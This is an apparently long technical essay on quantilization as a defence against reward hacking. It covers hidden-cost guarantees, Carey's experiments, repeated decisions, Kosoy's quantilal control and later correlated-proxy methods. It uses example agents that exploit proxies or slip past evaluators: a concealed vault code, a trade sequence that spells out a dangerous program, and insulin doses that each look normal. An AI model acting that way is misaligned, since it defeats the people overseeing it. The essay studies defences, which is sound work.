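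Carey studied the first premise through a "robust reward problem", which consists of a set of actions, a proxy utility, a distribution D taken from human demonstrations, and a set of hidden rewards that the designers consider possible. The hidden reward of an action is V − U, which is a hidden cost when negative and a hidden benefit when positive. As before, the adversary picks the worst case for the agent's strategy, here from the set of possible hidden rewards.

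If the adversary could pick any hidden reward, no strategy would have a guarantee. Carey therefore requires the demonstrations to be *k-adequate*, meaning that the average hidden reward under D is at least −k. When there are no hidden benefits, this is the usual constraint that the expected cost under D is at most k. But a hidden benefit on one action can offset a cost on another, so k no longer limits the costs alone when benefits are allowed.

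Suppose there are only two plans, an ordinary trade with a base probability of 0.9 and a proxy utility of 10, and a strange trade with a base probability of 0.1 and a proxy utility of 30. If k is 1, imitating D has an expected proxy utility of 12 and a guaranteed value of 11.

Suppose first that there are no hidden benefits. If the adversary spends the whole budget on the strange trade, its hidden cost is 10, and it is still worth 20. The 0.1-quantilizer, which always takes the strange trade, therefore guarantees 20. With k above 2, imitation would be better. (With only two plans the best q is always at one end or the other. It takes more plans, as in the five-plan example, for something in between to win.)

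Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to hidden benefits of at most b per action. Subtracting b from every hidden reward leaves only costs, whose average under D is at most k + b. The usual argument then limits the quantilizer's expected cost to (k + b)/q, and adding b back gives

G = (expected U under the q-quantilizer) + b − (k + b)/q.

A quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but hidden benefits increase the worst-case hidden cost of departing from D. In the five-plan example with k = 2, a possible benefit of b = 1 on each of the other plans lets the adversary raise the hidden cost of a₅ from 200 to 299, which lowers the guaranteed value of the 0.2-quantilizer from 16 to 12. The best q rises to 0.5 once b exceeds 1.2, and to 1 once b exceeds 6.2, at which point the agent should only imitate D.

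When hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. In the two-plan case, suppose the ordinary trade has a hidden benefit of 100. This adds 90 to the average under D, so the strange trade can have a hidden cost of 910 while the average stays at −1. Always taking the strange trade is then worth −880. The 0.5-quantilizer takes it one time in five and is worth −88. A larger benefit on the ordinary trade would allow a larger cost on the strange one, which would lower both values further. The imitator still gets 11, because it takes the two trades in the same proportions as D, so the hidden benefit and cost almost cancel. Always avoiding the strange trade has no guarantee either, since the adversary can put the benefit on the strange trade and the cost on the ordinary one.

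If costs have a limit L but benefits don't, either the maximiser or the imitator has the best guarantee. The maximiser can't lose more than L, so it guarantees 30 − L in the two-plan case, while the imitator still guarantees 11. The guarantees of quantilizers fall on a straight line between these two values.

| Possible hidden rewards | Imitating D | 0.5-quantilizer | Always the strange trade |
|---|---|---|---|
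| Unlimited costs, no benefits | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| Unlimited costs, benefits up to 5 | 11 | 7 | −25 |
| Unlimited costs and benefits | 11 | none | none |
| Costs up to 15, unlimited benefits | 11 | 11.4 | 15 |
| Costs up to 25, unlimited benefits | 11 | 10.3 | 5 |

With more plans, the quantilizer can do worse than both the maximiser and the imitator. In the five-plan example, the 0.2-quantilizer never takes a₁, so the adversary can give a₁ a large hidden benefit to offset the full cost L on every plan the agent does take. The quantilizer then loses as much as the maximiser but starts from a lower score. If L is 50, the maximiser guarantees 50, the imitator 6.2 and the 0.2-quantilizer −24. If L is 200, the figures are −100, 6.2 and −174.

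Carey states this last theorem too strongly, putting every strategy's guarantee below both the maximiser's and the imitator's. This is false because the maximiser's own guarantee is sometimes above the imitator's. The proof shows that the adversary can hold any strategy to a weighted average of the two guarantees, so no strategy can beat the larger one, which is enough for the conclusion.

Carey thinks it is unrealistic to assume a limit on losses, because an AI's actions could do astronomical harm. For an agent with a fully general task, Carey would assume that hidden rewards are unlimited in both directions, which leaves imitation as the only option. That favours projects such as emulating brains or breaking human reasoning into small steps for a machine to copy, though Carey expects these to improve the speed of thinking more than its quality.

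For a narrower task, it may be reasonable to assume that hidden rewards are never positive. Carey's conditions are that a modest improvement on the human demonstrator is enough, that people have put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations, and that the agent doesn't make very large unseen benefits rarer. The proxy must also rate some fairly common actions well above the average; otherwise there is no reason to depart from imitation.

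### Harms and benefits that cancel

How much hidden benefits matter depends on how the designers determine k. If they count only the proxy's overstatements, as in the original definition of hidden cost, the ordinary guarantee holds whatever the benefits are. In the two-plan case with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 910, they would get a budget of 91 instead of 1 and see that the agent shouldn't act.

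But past experience often shows only the net result. A trader's clients may have done well over twenty years because large unseen harms and large unseen benefits happened to balance. Taylor raised this worry in the September 2015 post that introduced the cost constraint. Small causes can have large distant effects, so most ordinary actions may turn out either very good or very bad, and a superintelligent agent might be able to predict which. Sampling from D would then have a high expected cost, offset by an equally high expected benefit, and a quantilizer may keep most of the cost without the benefit.

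Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of unseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of unseen harm. Imitating D then has an average unseen effect of zero, although the average hidden cost is 500 if the benefits are not counted. If the proxy's ranking is unrelated to these effects, the top tenth is also evenly split, and the quantilizer's expected loss is zero. If 55 per cent of the top tenth are harmful, the expected loss is 100, which equals the highest score in the trading example. If all of them are harmful, the expected loss is 1,000.

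The guarantee has to allow for the last case because a bound on the average cost doesn't rule it out. It is much less clear whether anything like it would happen. An agent that can't foresee distant effects can't deliberately select for them, but its ranking may still be correlated with them, for instance if the most profitable trades also unsettle markets. The danger is greater if the agent foresees these effects and its proxy rewards some of the harmful ones. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice and whether it can be reduced.

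### How much one has to know about the base distribution

The second premise, that the expected hidden cost under D is low, needs more evidence the smaller q is. As the cost constraint implies, a market crash with a probability of one in a million under D may have a probability of one in 10,000 under a 0.01-quantilizer. It reaches that figure only if every plan that causes a crash is in the top 1 per cent by proxy utility, which is quite likely if crashes are profitable. If proxy utility were unrelated to whether a plan causes a crash, the probability would stay near one in a million.

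Suppose a system may cause a crash at most once in 10,000 decisions. To be 95 per cent confident that an imitator meets this limit, designers need records of about 30,000 independent decisions without a crash. A 0.01-quantilizer can make a crash up to a hundred times as likely, so its base distribution must have a crash probability below one in a million. Showing that with the same confidence takes about three million such records.

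Even three million records are reassuring only about circumstances like the recorded ones. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post on building AI by copying people, shares another's concern that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An agent that trades in a crisis needs a base distribution of what people do in a crisis, and there may be few records of that.

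MIRI likewise cautions that quantilization "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution". If D comes from a generative model, the designers can change it by rewording the prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking the model for the plans of a good and extremely capable person. This brings the sampled plans up to the best human level but also makes bad outcomes more likely.

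If one person in a hundred fits the description used to restrict D, the restriction makes any action at most 100 times as likely. A 0.01-quantilizer can then multiply that probability by up to another 100. An action that one person in a million would take could therefore have a probability of one in a hundred.

The model also has to imitate people faithfully. The Arbital article *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes training an imitator against a second model, the distinguisher, which tries to tell the imitator's answers from a person's. If people always solve a Sudoku puzzle and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can detect the failure by checking the solution.

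Rare failures are harder to catch. Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a disastrous action that no person would take. A distinguisher that sees a thousand of the imitator's answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that action. But if the action scores well, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it once in a hundred decisions, and a 0.0001-quantilizer may take it every time.

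### A predictor that is too good

A nearly perfect imitation raises the opposite problem. In a forum discussion of quantilizers, one reader pointed out that a very good predictor of a person might forecast what that person will do with near certainty. Any remaining spread in the predictions would then reflect the learning algorithm more than the person.

Suppose the predictor gives one action a probability of 0.9999. All the others together have 0.0001, so a 0.01-quantilizer can choose something else at most 1 per cent of the time and is in effect an imitator. To choose a better action most of the time, it would need a q below 0.0002, and it would then draw mainly from the 0.0001 of probability that reflects the predictor's remaining uncertainty.

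The reply in that discussion admitted to having no great answer, but suggested that people often fail to take a plan because they didn't happen to think of it, not because they judged it bad. One could therefore predict what the person would do in varied circumstances, for example if the options were in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or the person had just been thinking of some random word. The mixture of these predictions would serve as D.

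This restores some spread, but the variations must not make the decision worse. The reply gives an example of one that does. If the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket, changing the temperature makes the answer worse. In the trading example, varying the order of the five plans on the screen is probably harmless, but varying the reported share prices would produce trades that suit the altered prices instead of the real ones.

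Another participant proposed a base distribution that does not draw on human behaviour and instead weights each action by how little it would change the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. This would make the agent explicitly low-impact without a complicated model of people. But it would also remove the main reason to expect a small k, which is that people have long taken ordinary actions and survived them. The designers would need a separate argument that actions that are low-impact in this sense also have low hidden costs.

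### A poor choice of q, or a hopeless proxy

Armstrong described how quantilization can fail even in a promising situation. Most actions are harmless and have middling scores, a smaller group is harmless and scores better, and a very small tail scores best but is very costly. The agent takes too many mediocre actions if q is too large, and draws only from the costly tail if q is too small. In the trading example, the agent usually takes the mediocre a₂ at q = 0.5 and always takes the harmful a₅ at q = 0.01.

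In Armstrong's other case, a high score requires a high cost. Suppose the hidden cost of each trading plan is twice its proxy utility, so that V = −U. Expected V is then −8.2 for imitating D, −26 for the 0.2-quantilizer and −100 for the maximiser. No value of q helps, which Armstrong attributes to the designers having chosen a terrible proxy.

Someone with a correct cost budget would see this, because the average hidden cost under D is now 16.4, above the limit of 8.2 beyond which the agent should do nothing. But the promising situation and the hopeless one can have identical proxy scores, so studying the scores won't distinguish them. Armstrong suggested asking question-answering AI systems how the scores are distributed across the possible actions, but noted that nobody can calculate the hidden costs in the same way.

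Armstrong also suggested arranging the task so that good plans are easy to find. For the capped goal of building one paperclip, the designers could put simple machinery for melting and stretching steel within reach. One safe plan probably has many similar plans around it, so the top fraction of D should contain a fair number of them. The designers still need to correctly predict that a safe plan exists. For a paperclip, they can do this by working out how they would make one themselves.

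### Guarding only against learnable costs

A commenter on Taylor's September 2015 post proposed weakening the first premise. This was evidently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, since Taylor's reply mentions the commenter's own post on mimicry, and Christiano was writing about that subject. He objected that there seemed to be no tractable way to sample from a quantilizer's distribution in general, and no normal way to train one either, because nobody has access to the objective that covers all possible costs. He suggested guarding only against cost functions that a model can learn, so that developers could train the agent against that model.

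Taylor replied that simple sampling works as long as q isn't too low, and that an adversarial game might do the same job without learning a cost function. A second system would bet, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the agent or from D. Suppose each source is equally likely, a correct bet on the agent wins 1, and a wrong one loses 1/q. The average profit from betting on action a is then

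½ × [S(a) − D(a)/q].

This is positive exactly when the agent breaks the probability cap. A perfect bettor would therefore profit from every violation, and an agent trained to prevent that profit would satisfy the full cost constraint. Christiano answered that he had in mind cases where 1/q samples are too many to draw and the agent has to search for good actions. He also pointed out that such a game again covers only learnable costs, because a real bettor spots only the violations it has learned to recognise.

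Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, probably the post Taylor meant, describes a related game. A human and an AI both attempt a task, and an evaluator learns to tell their outputs apart. The AI tries to pass for the human. The human always completes the task, but tries to do it in a way that could pass for the AI's, so that the AI can copy it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that a clever enough evaluator can settle on its model before the human starts. The human can then inspect that model and plan around it, instead of guessing what the evaluator might learn later.

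The game offers some protection against catastrophes. A human is very unlikely to cause one, so an evaluator that can recognise catastrophic consequences will treat them as a sign that the AI acted rather than the human, which gives the AI an incentive to avoid them. This protection depends on the evaluator's ability, and Arbital mentions experimental evidence that the AI and the evaluator need to be roughly equal in ability.

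Suppose an agent writes reports, each with an eight-digit reference number that people choose at random. A bank's vault opens with an eight-digit code that changes every day according to a secret formula, and opening it would raise the agent's proxy utility. Under D, the day's code has a one in 100 million chance of appearing, so a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in a million chance of using it. If the agent has worked out the formula but the evaluator hasn't, the agent can use the right code every day and the numbers will still look random to the evaluator. The original constraint covers this harm because it applies to every cost function, including those that nobody involved could compute.

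### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximiser can exploit.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy utility | True utility | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Minus the number of steps taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the run plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
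| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for time spent with the ball between the upper bumpers | Trapped the ball between those bumpers |

Here an "action" is a way of playing a whole episode. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours, and the pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. Carey did five training runs for each setting and compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and one trained to maximise the proxy.

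The quantilizers had a higher true utility than the maximiser in all three tasks. The evidence that they outperform imitation is weaker, since only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better. The paper's description of its method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the one quantilizer that clearly outperformed imitation is outside the stated range.

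The results don't match the theory. Video Pinball was the only task in which the hidden reward could never be positive, so it was the only one where a quantilizer had a useful guarantee. In the other two, hidden rewards had no upper or lower limit, and imitation is the better choice in theory. Yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper, one of those two. Carey explains that people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so the quantilizer was learning from better demonstrations. A proxy can evidently be useful across the range of human behaviour without a worst-case guarantee.

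Video Pinball was also a poor test of the guarantee because the trained agents' proxy scores showed no clear trend as q fell. Giving the agent better games to copy didn't reliably raise its score, which suggests that the problem was learning to imitate rather than hidden costs. With 380 games, q = 0.1 leaves 38 to learn from, and q = 0.01 leaves about four.

The trained agents in Hopper also weren't strict quantilizers, because at each step they used the average of the joint movements the network predicted instead of drawing one at random. If half the demonstrators pushed a joint forward and half pushed it back, the agent would hold it still, which none of them did. The probability cap does not cover such behaviour, so the success in Hopper is evidence for learning from well-chosen demonstrations more than for the guarantee.

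Carey also notes that Nikhil Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 while working on planning with a learned world model. Their proxy utility is the model's prediction of how well a plan will perform. They didn't analyse in much detail why the method works, but the premise about D is unusually plausible in their setting. If a model was trained on the same kind of behaviour that D describes, its errors on that behaviour should be small on average, and developers can measure them by comparing its predictions with what actually happened.

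## Repeated decisions

A trading agent makes thousands of decisions, and designers can quantilize each decision separately or the whole sequence at once. Quantilizing each decision is easier because the agent only has to rank the options for that decision. But without a further assumption about hidden costs, the total cost can then be far more than 1/q times the total cost of following D.

### Two games

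Taylor shows the difference with two independent games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, so the expected total utility is 1. Let q be 0.125.

Suppose the agent treats the pair of games as one decision. The possible pairs (x, y) fill a square of area 1, and the best eighth of them is the corner triangle where x + y is at least 1.5. The agent draws a pair uniformly from this triangle and earns about 1.67 on average. Each pair in the triangle is 8 times as likely as under D, so for any cost function the expected cost is at most 8 times what it is under D.

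If the agent instead quantilizes each game at 12.5 per cent, it names two numbers between 0.875 and 1 and earns 1.875 on average. These pairs fill a square of area 1/64, so each is 64 times as likely as under D. If all the hidden cost lies in that square, the agent's expected cost is 64 times D's.

The second agent earns more only because it departs further from D. An agent that quantilizes the pair at 1/64 has the same limit of 64 and earns slightly more, about 1.882. An agent that handles the games separately would need a q of about 0.354 in each to stay within a factor of 8, and would earn 1.646. Treating the pair as one decision earns more because the agent can make up for a low number in one game with a high one in the other. For example, it may name 0.6 in the first game as long as it names at least 0.9 in the second.

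### How the bound grows

For n independent decisions, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions. If the agent quantilizes each decision with the same q, then

S(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ D(a₁)/q × … × D(aₙ)/q = (1/q)ⁿ × D(a₁, …, aₙ).

The limit on expected cost is therefore (1/q)ⁿ times the expected cost under D. Even with q = 0.5, which excludes only the worse half of D each time, this factor is about a million after 20 decisions. Each decision adds at most ln(1/q) to the max-divergence, so a fixed limit for the whole sequence has to be divided among the decisions.

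To limit the factor for 1,000 decisions to 100, the agent needs a q of about 0.9954 for each decision, which excludes less than half a per cent of D. If each decision is one of Taylor's number games, this agent earns only about 502 in total, compared with 500 for sampling from D. An agent that ranks whole sequences and draws one from the top 1 per cent has the same limit of 100 and earns about 524. An agent that quantilizes each game at 1 per cent earns 995, but its limit is 100^1000.

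When a task requires the agent to react to events, it should rank policies, which are rules that fix its action in every situation it may meet. Carey treats multi-step tasks this way, letting A be the set of policies. The original theorem then applies without change and covers every possible cost of an episode. But the agent has to draw its policy once, at the start. If it draws a new one from the top fraction every day, the daily factors multiply as before.

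### Costs that add up

Quantilizing each decision would be acceptable if the harm done by a sequence were simply the sum of the harms done by its actions. Taylor calls the resulting requirement the *additive cost constraint*. It demands the usual inequality only for cost functions of the form

c(a₁, …, aₙ) = c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ),

where no cᵢ is ever negative. (Taylor states it for two games with the same cost function in both, but the proof works equally well for n games with different ones.)

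The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Each decision satisfies the probability cap, so the expected value of cᵢ under the agent is at most 1/q times its expected value under D. Adding these n inequalities gives

E_S[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_D[c],

which is the original bound, however large n is. If the trading agent uses the 0.2-quantilizer on five days and the harmful plan a₅ costs 200 each time, its expected cost is 50 and the human trader's is 10. The factor is still five, although the full constraint would only guarantee a factor of 3,125.

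The proof uses the probabilities for one decision at a time, so the additive constraint does not account for patterns across decisions. Taylor gives an example in which all the harm comes from such a pattern. Every minute, a trading AI either buys or sells one share, each with probability one half under D. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trading AI's sequence of purchases and sales matches the code of a dangerous AI, the computer runs that code.

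In each minute, the AI's choice was only twice as likely as under D, so the additive constraint with q = 0.5 allows this behaviour. But if every bit must be right, D would produce the file with probability 2 to the power of −1,000,000, which is a decimal point followed by about 300,000 zeros. The failure is worse if the AI tosses a coin at the start and follows either the program or its exact opposite. Each minute's trade is then a purchase or a sale with equal probability, as under D, so the additive constraint holds even with q = 1, yet the harmful program runs half the time.

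Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade separately would not lead to this outcome, and suspects that the method is usually harmless. Taylor therefore asks for a constraint between the two, which would allow something like separate quantilization but forbid writing the program. A cap on probabilities cannot make this distinction in Taylor's example. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks the two options by profit always takes the more profitable one. If future prices are known, its trades write one particular file with certainty, and that file was as unlikely under D as the harmful one. This agent differs from the one that writes the harmful program only in that there is no reason to expect profitable trades to spell out a program. A constraint that separates the two agents has to take account of which sequences might be harmful or how the agent chose its sequence.

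### Quantilal control

The additive proof also requires that no decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. Most tasks violate this. Suppose a trading account becomes dangerously indebted only after ten risky trades in a row, and a human makes each with probability 0.5. The human ends up in debt about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that makes each risky trade with probability 0.6 raises the probability of each action by a factor of only 1.2, but ends up in debt about six times as often. The factors of 1.2 multiply across the ten trades even though costs are additive here, since the harm depends only on a single state of the account.

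Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, deals with this by limiting how often the agent visits each state instead of how often it takes each action. The setting is a *finite Markov decision process*, a standard model of repeated choice with finitely many states and actions. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, and each state s has a reward R(s). Future rewards count for less under geometric discounting, which gives each step λ times the weight of the one before, for some λ between 0 and 1.

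Let v(s) be the discounted share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and let v₀(s) be the same for a trusted reference policy, which replaces D. The hidden cost is an unknown non-negative penalty on each state, and its average under the reference policy is at most k. (Kosoy writes η for this budget.) As in the single decision, the adversary does best to put the whole budget on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. The guaranteed value of a policy is therefore

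G = Σ v(s)R(s) − k × [largest value of v(s)/v₀(s)].

The policy with the highest G is called *quantilal*. The formula is the earlier guarantee with 1/q replaced by the largest ratio of visits.

For example, suppose a trader starts at a desk, where the reward is 0. From there the trader can wait, make an ordinary trade for a reward of 20, or make a strange trade for a reward of 100. After any trade, the trader returns to the desk on the next step. Under the reference policy, the trader waits 50 per cent of the time, makes an ordinary trade 48 per cent of the time and makes a strange trade 2 per cent of the time. With λ = 2/3 and k = 2, the policies compare as follows.

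| Policy | Share at the desk | Share in ordinary trades | Share in strange trades | Expected reward | Largest ratio | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Always an ordinary trade | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 8 | 1.67 | 4.7 |
| Always a strange trade | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Quantilal | 0.60 | 0.384 | 0.016 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

The quantilal policy never waits at the desk. It makes an ordinary trade 96 per cent of the time and a strange one the other 4 per cent. In this example, this policy is best for any budget between 0.8 and 5.8.

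This differs from sampling from a top fraction of the states, because the agent can choose only among the visit shares that some policy produces. Scaling up the best fraction of v₀ usually gives shares that no policy can achieve. In this example, the two kinds of trade make up the best quarter of the reference policy's time, and G would be 15.2 if the agent could spend all its time in them. But every trade leads back to the desk, so every policy spends at least 60 per cent of its time there.

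The quantilal policy can be *stationary*, which means that its action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on the time or on what happened before. To see why, take any policy, however complicated, and calculate how often it takes each action during its discounted visits to each state. A stationary policy that uses those proportions has the same visit shares. With geometric discounting, the shares must satisfy a balance equation:

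v(t) = (1 − λ) × [probability of starting in t] + λ × [probability of moving to t from a state drawn according to v].

Both policies satisfy this equation with the same action proportions, and the equation has only one solution for given proportions, so the two policies have the same visit shares. G depends on the policy only through these shares, so replacing the complicated policy with the stationary one does not change G.

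But the policy may need to randomise, because spreading visits over several states can keep the largest ratio down. In the example, a policy that uses a single action at the desk can guarantee only 4.7 at best, by always making an ordinary trade.

### Computing the policy

Kosoy had already shown how to approximate a quantilal policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* removes the approximation by writing the problem as a *linear program*, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are G and, for each state s and action a, the discounted share of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in s taking a. The program maximises G under these conditions:

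- No φ(s, a) is negative, and all of them together add up to 1.
- The shares satisfy the balance equation.
- φ(s, a) = 0 for every state that the reference policy never visits.
- For every state s that it does visit, G ≤ Σ v(t)R(t) − k × v(s)/v₀(s), where v(s) is the sum of φ(s, a) over all actions.

The last condition has one inequality for each state on which the adversary might spend the budget. G must satisfy all of them, so the program maximises the worst case. The agent then takes action a in state s with probability φ(s, a)/v(s), and it can choose any action in a state it never visits.

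Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilization is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the calculation requires the designers to know the states, the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state. It also keeps the additive assumption that the total cost is a weighted sum of penalties on individual states.

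### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* starts from a limit on the number of states in which the reward is wrong. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if the agent observes a different reward there from the true one. The agent knows that at most m of the N states are corrupt, but not which ones. (The paper calls this number q; it has nothing to do with the quantile.)

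Everitt and colleagues first show that such a limit doesn't protect an agent that settles on the one state that looks best. That state may be corrupt, and the agent's average loss is then close to the maximum. The same can happen to a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. If it can't check which states are corrupt, it ends up favouring some particular observed reward, and a corrupt state may show that reward.

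The paper's quantilising agent instead settles in a randomly chosen state with an observed reward of at least δ. Its guarantee requires three assumptions besides the limit on corrupt states: the agent can reach any state from any other, it can stay in any state, and high true rewards are common. The third assumption means that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half the states have a true reward of one half or more.

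At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the test, and at most m of them are worthless. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

δ × [1 − m/((1 − δ)N)].

This is largest at δ = 1 − √(m/N), and the average regret per step, compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards, is at most

1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. It rises to 0.19 for 1 per cent and 0.53 for 10 per cent.

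The result is closer to Taylor's than it looks. Suppose D is the uniform distribution over states. A corrupt state can overstate its reward by at most 1, so the average hidden cost under D is at most m/N, which serves as the cost budget k. The agent draws from at least the top √k fraction of states, so it loses at most k/√k to corruption. The designers no longer need to trust a human's behaviour, but they must believe that corrupt states are rare and good ones common.

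Everitt and colleagues point out that when the agent can't stay in one place, picking at random among policies with a high observed reward can fail badly. If many routes lead through one corrupt state, many high-scoring policies get their reward there, and choosing among them at random gives no protection. Their general agent therefore looks for separate groups of states, each supplying enough reward to support its own policy, and picks a policy with a probability proportional to the size of its group. The resulting bound is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, and Everitt and colleagues describe the method as unsuitable for practical use.

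They tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The other tiles were worth 0.1. With four goals, standard Q-learning, which learns to maximise the observed reward, earned an average true reward of about 0.01, and a softmax version earned 0.11. The quantilising agent earned 0.77 with δ = 0.8, the value the theory recommends. With only one goal, it earned 0.05 at that setting and 0.38 at δ = 0.2. Good tiles were rare in all these grids, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold, and the result with one goal shows how much this can matter. Results also varied widely between runs because each depended heavily on which tile the agent happened to pick.

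### Later limits on visits

More recent methods also compare the states that an agent visits with those that a trusted policy visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy and true rewards have correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of v/v₀ under the agent's own visits, minus 1. Quantilal control instead penalises the largest value of this ratio. In the trading example, the divergence is 0.12 for the quantilal policy and about 15.5 for always making strange trades.

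With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × divergence)].

If an agent makes the right-hand side positive, it has provably improved on the base policy. Limiting changes to the action probabilities alone gives no such guarantee in general. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin each time, so that every dose looked normal, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Penalties on the action probabilities achieved −73.4 thousand at best, whereas the chi-squared penalty on visits to states and actions achieved −47.6 thousand. With no penalty, the true reward was −599 thousand.

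Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same assumption into a worst-case problem much like Kosoy's. The adversary may choose any true reward that has the required correlation with the proxy and a fixed mean and variance under the reference policy. The problem can allow hidden benefits as well as hidden costs because the fixed variance limits how large either can be on states that the reference policy visits often. The adversary is unconstrained on states that the reference policy never visits, so the guarantee excludes them, as Taylor's does. In simulations, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

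A penalty on visits can also block the improvements designers want. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in several small grid environments: a safe one, one that exploits the faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no weight on the penalty ranked the third policy above the other two. Suppose the real improvement gains 10 points of observed reward at a divergence of 2, and the exploit gains 100 at a divergence of 4. The weight must be below 5 for the improvement to beat the safe policy, but above 45 for it to beat the exploit.

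### Between additive costs and every cost

All these methods improve on limiting each action separately, but they still assume that the true reward is a sum over individual steps. None of them would capture the harm in the share-trading example if the state included only the current share price.

The designers can change this by making the state record every trade so far. "The file contains a dangerous program" is then a property of a single state, and a penalty can apply to it. Each state now corresponds to one history, so limiting the ratio of visits is the same as applying Taylor's original cap to whole histories. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the record. With two options per minute, a record of the last ten trades has 1,024 versions, and a record of a million trades has 2 to the power of 1,000,000. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number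 of states is useless for the longer record.

The same idea gives a range of constraints for independent decisions. Suppose the total cost is a sum of non-negative terms, each of which depends on at most w consecutive decisions. If the agent quantilizes every decision separately, each term, and therefore the total, can grow by a factor of at most (1/q)ʷ, however many decisions there are. Setting w to 1 gives the additive constraint, and setting it to n gives the full one. For 1,000 of the number games, keeping (1/q)ʷ at 100 has the following effect.

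| How many consecutive decisions can combine to cause harm | q for each decision | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 995 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 685 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 502 |

For w = 10, separate quantilization earns more than the 524 earned by an agent that draws a whole sequence from the top 1 per cent, because it doesn't have to guard against patterns longer than ten decisions. This helps if the designers have reason to think harms come from short runs of actions, such as a week of increasingly risky trades. It doesn't protect against a harm that takes a million steps to cause, and a capable agent may be better than its designers at finding such a harm. Guarding only against learnable costs, as Christiano proposed, would cover at most some of these long patterns. Taylor's question about a constraint that permits ordinary step-by-step quantilization but rules out the hidden program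 still has no general answer.

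## How much a quantilizer can achieve, and whether it stays mild

A smaller q lets a quantilizer improve further on the behaviour that D describes, but it also weakens the limit on hidden costs. We can compare the two effects by measuring optimisation in bits, the same unit as the max-divergence. A q-quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation. One bit discards the worst half of D, two bits discard the worst three quarters, and each additional bit doubles the cost multiplier 1/q.

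If proxy utility under D follows a bell curve, each bit adds less to the expected score than the one before.

| q | Bits | Expected score, in standard deviations above D's average | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 100 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 4.9 | 1 million |
| One in a billion | 29.9 | 6.2 | 1 billion |

The first 6.6 bits of optimisation gain 2.7 standard deviations. The next 23 bits add only 3.5 standard deviations, while the cost multiplier grows by a factor of ten million.

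Stronger optimisation can also cause new kinds of failure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A developer who tests a quantilizer at 3 bits of optimisation may therefore see none of the failures that occur at 30 bits.

### Tasks that people almost never accomplish

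The inequality that limits how often a quantilizer causes a market crash also limits how often it succeeds. If an action drawn from D accomplishes some task with probability r, then any agent that meets the cost constraint, whatever its algorithm, accomplishes the task with probability at most r/q.

Suppose the designers want an even chance of success, and D causes some catastrophe once in a million decisions.

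| How often D accomplishes the task | Largest q that allows an even chance | Bits | Limit on the probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.000005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 9.0 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 18.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000002 | 28.9 | 1 |

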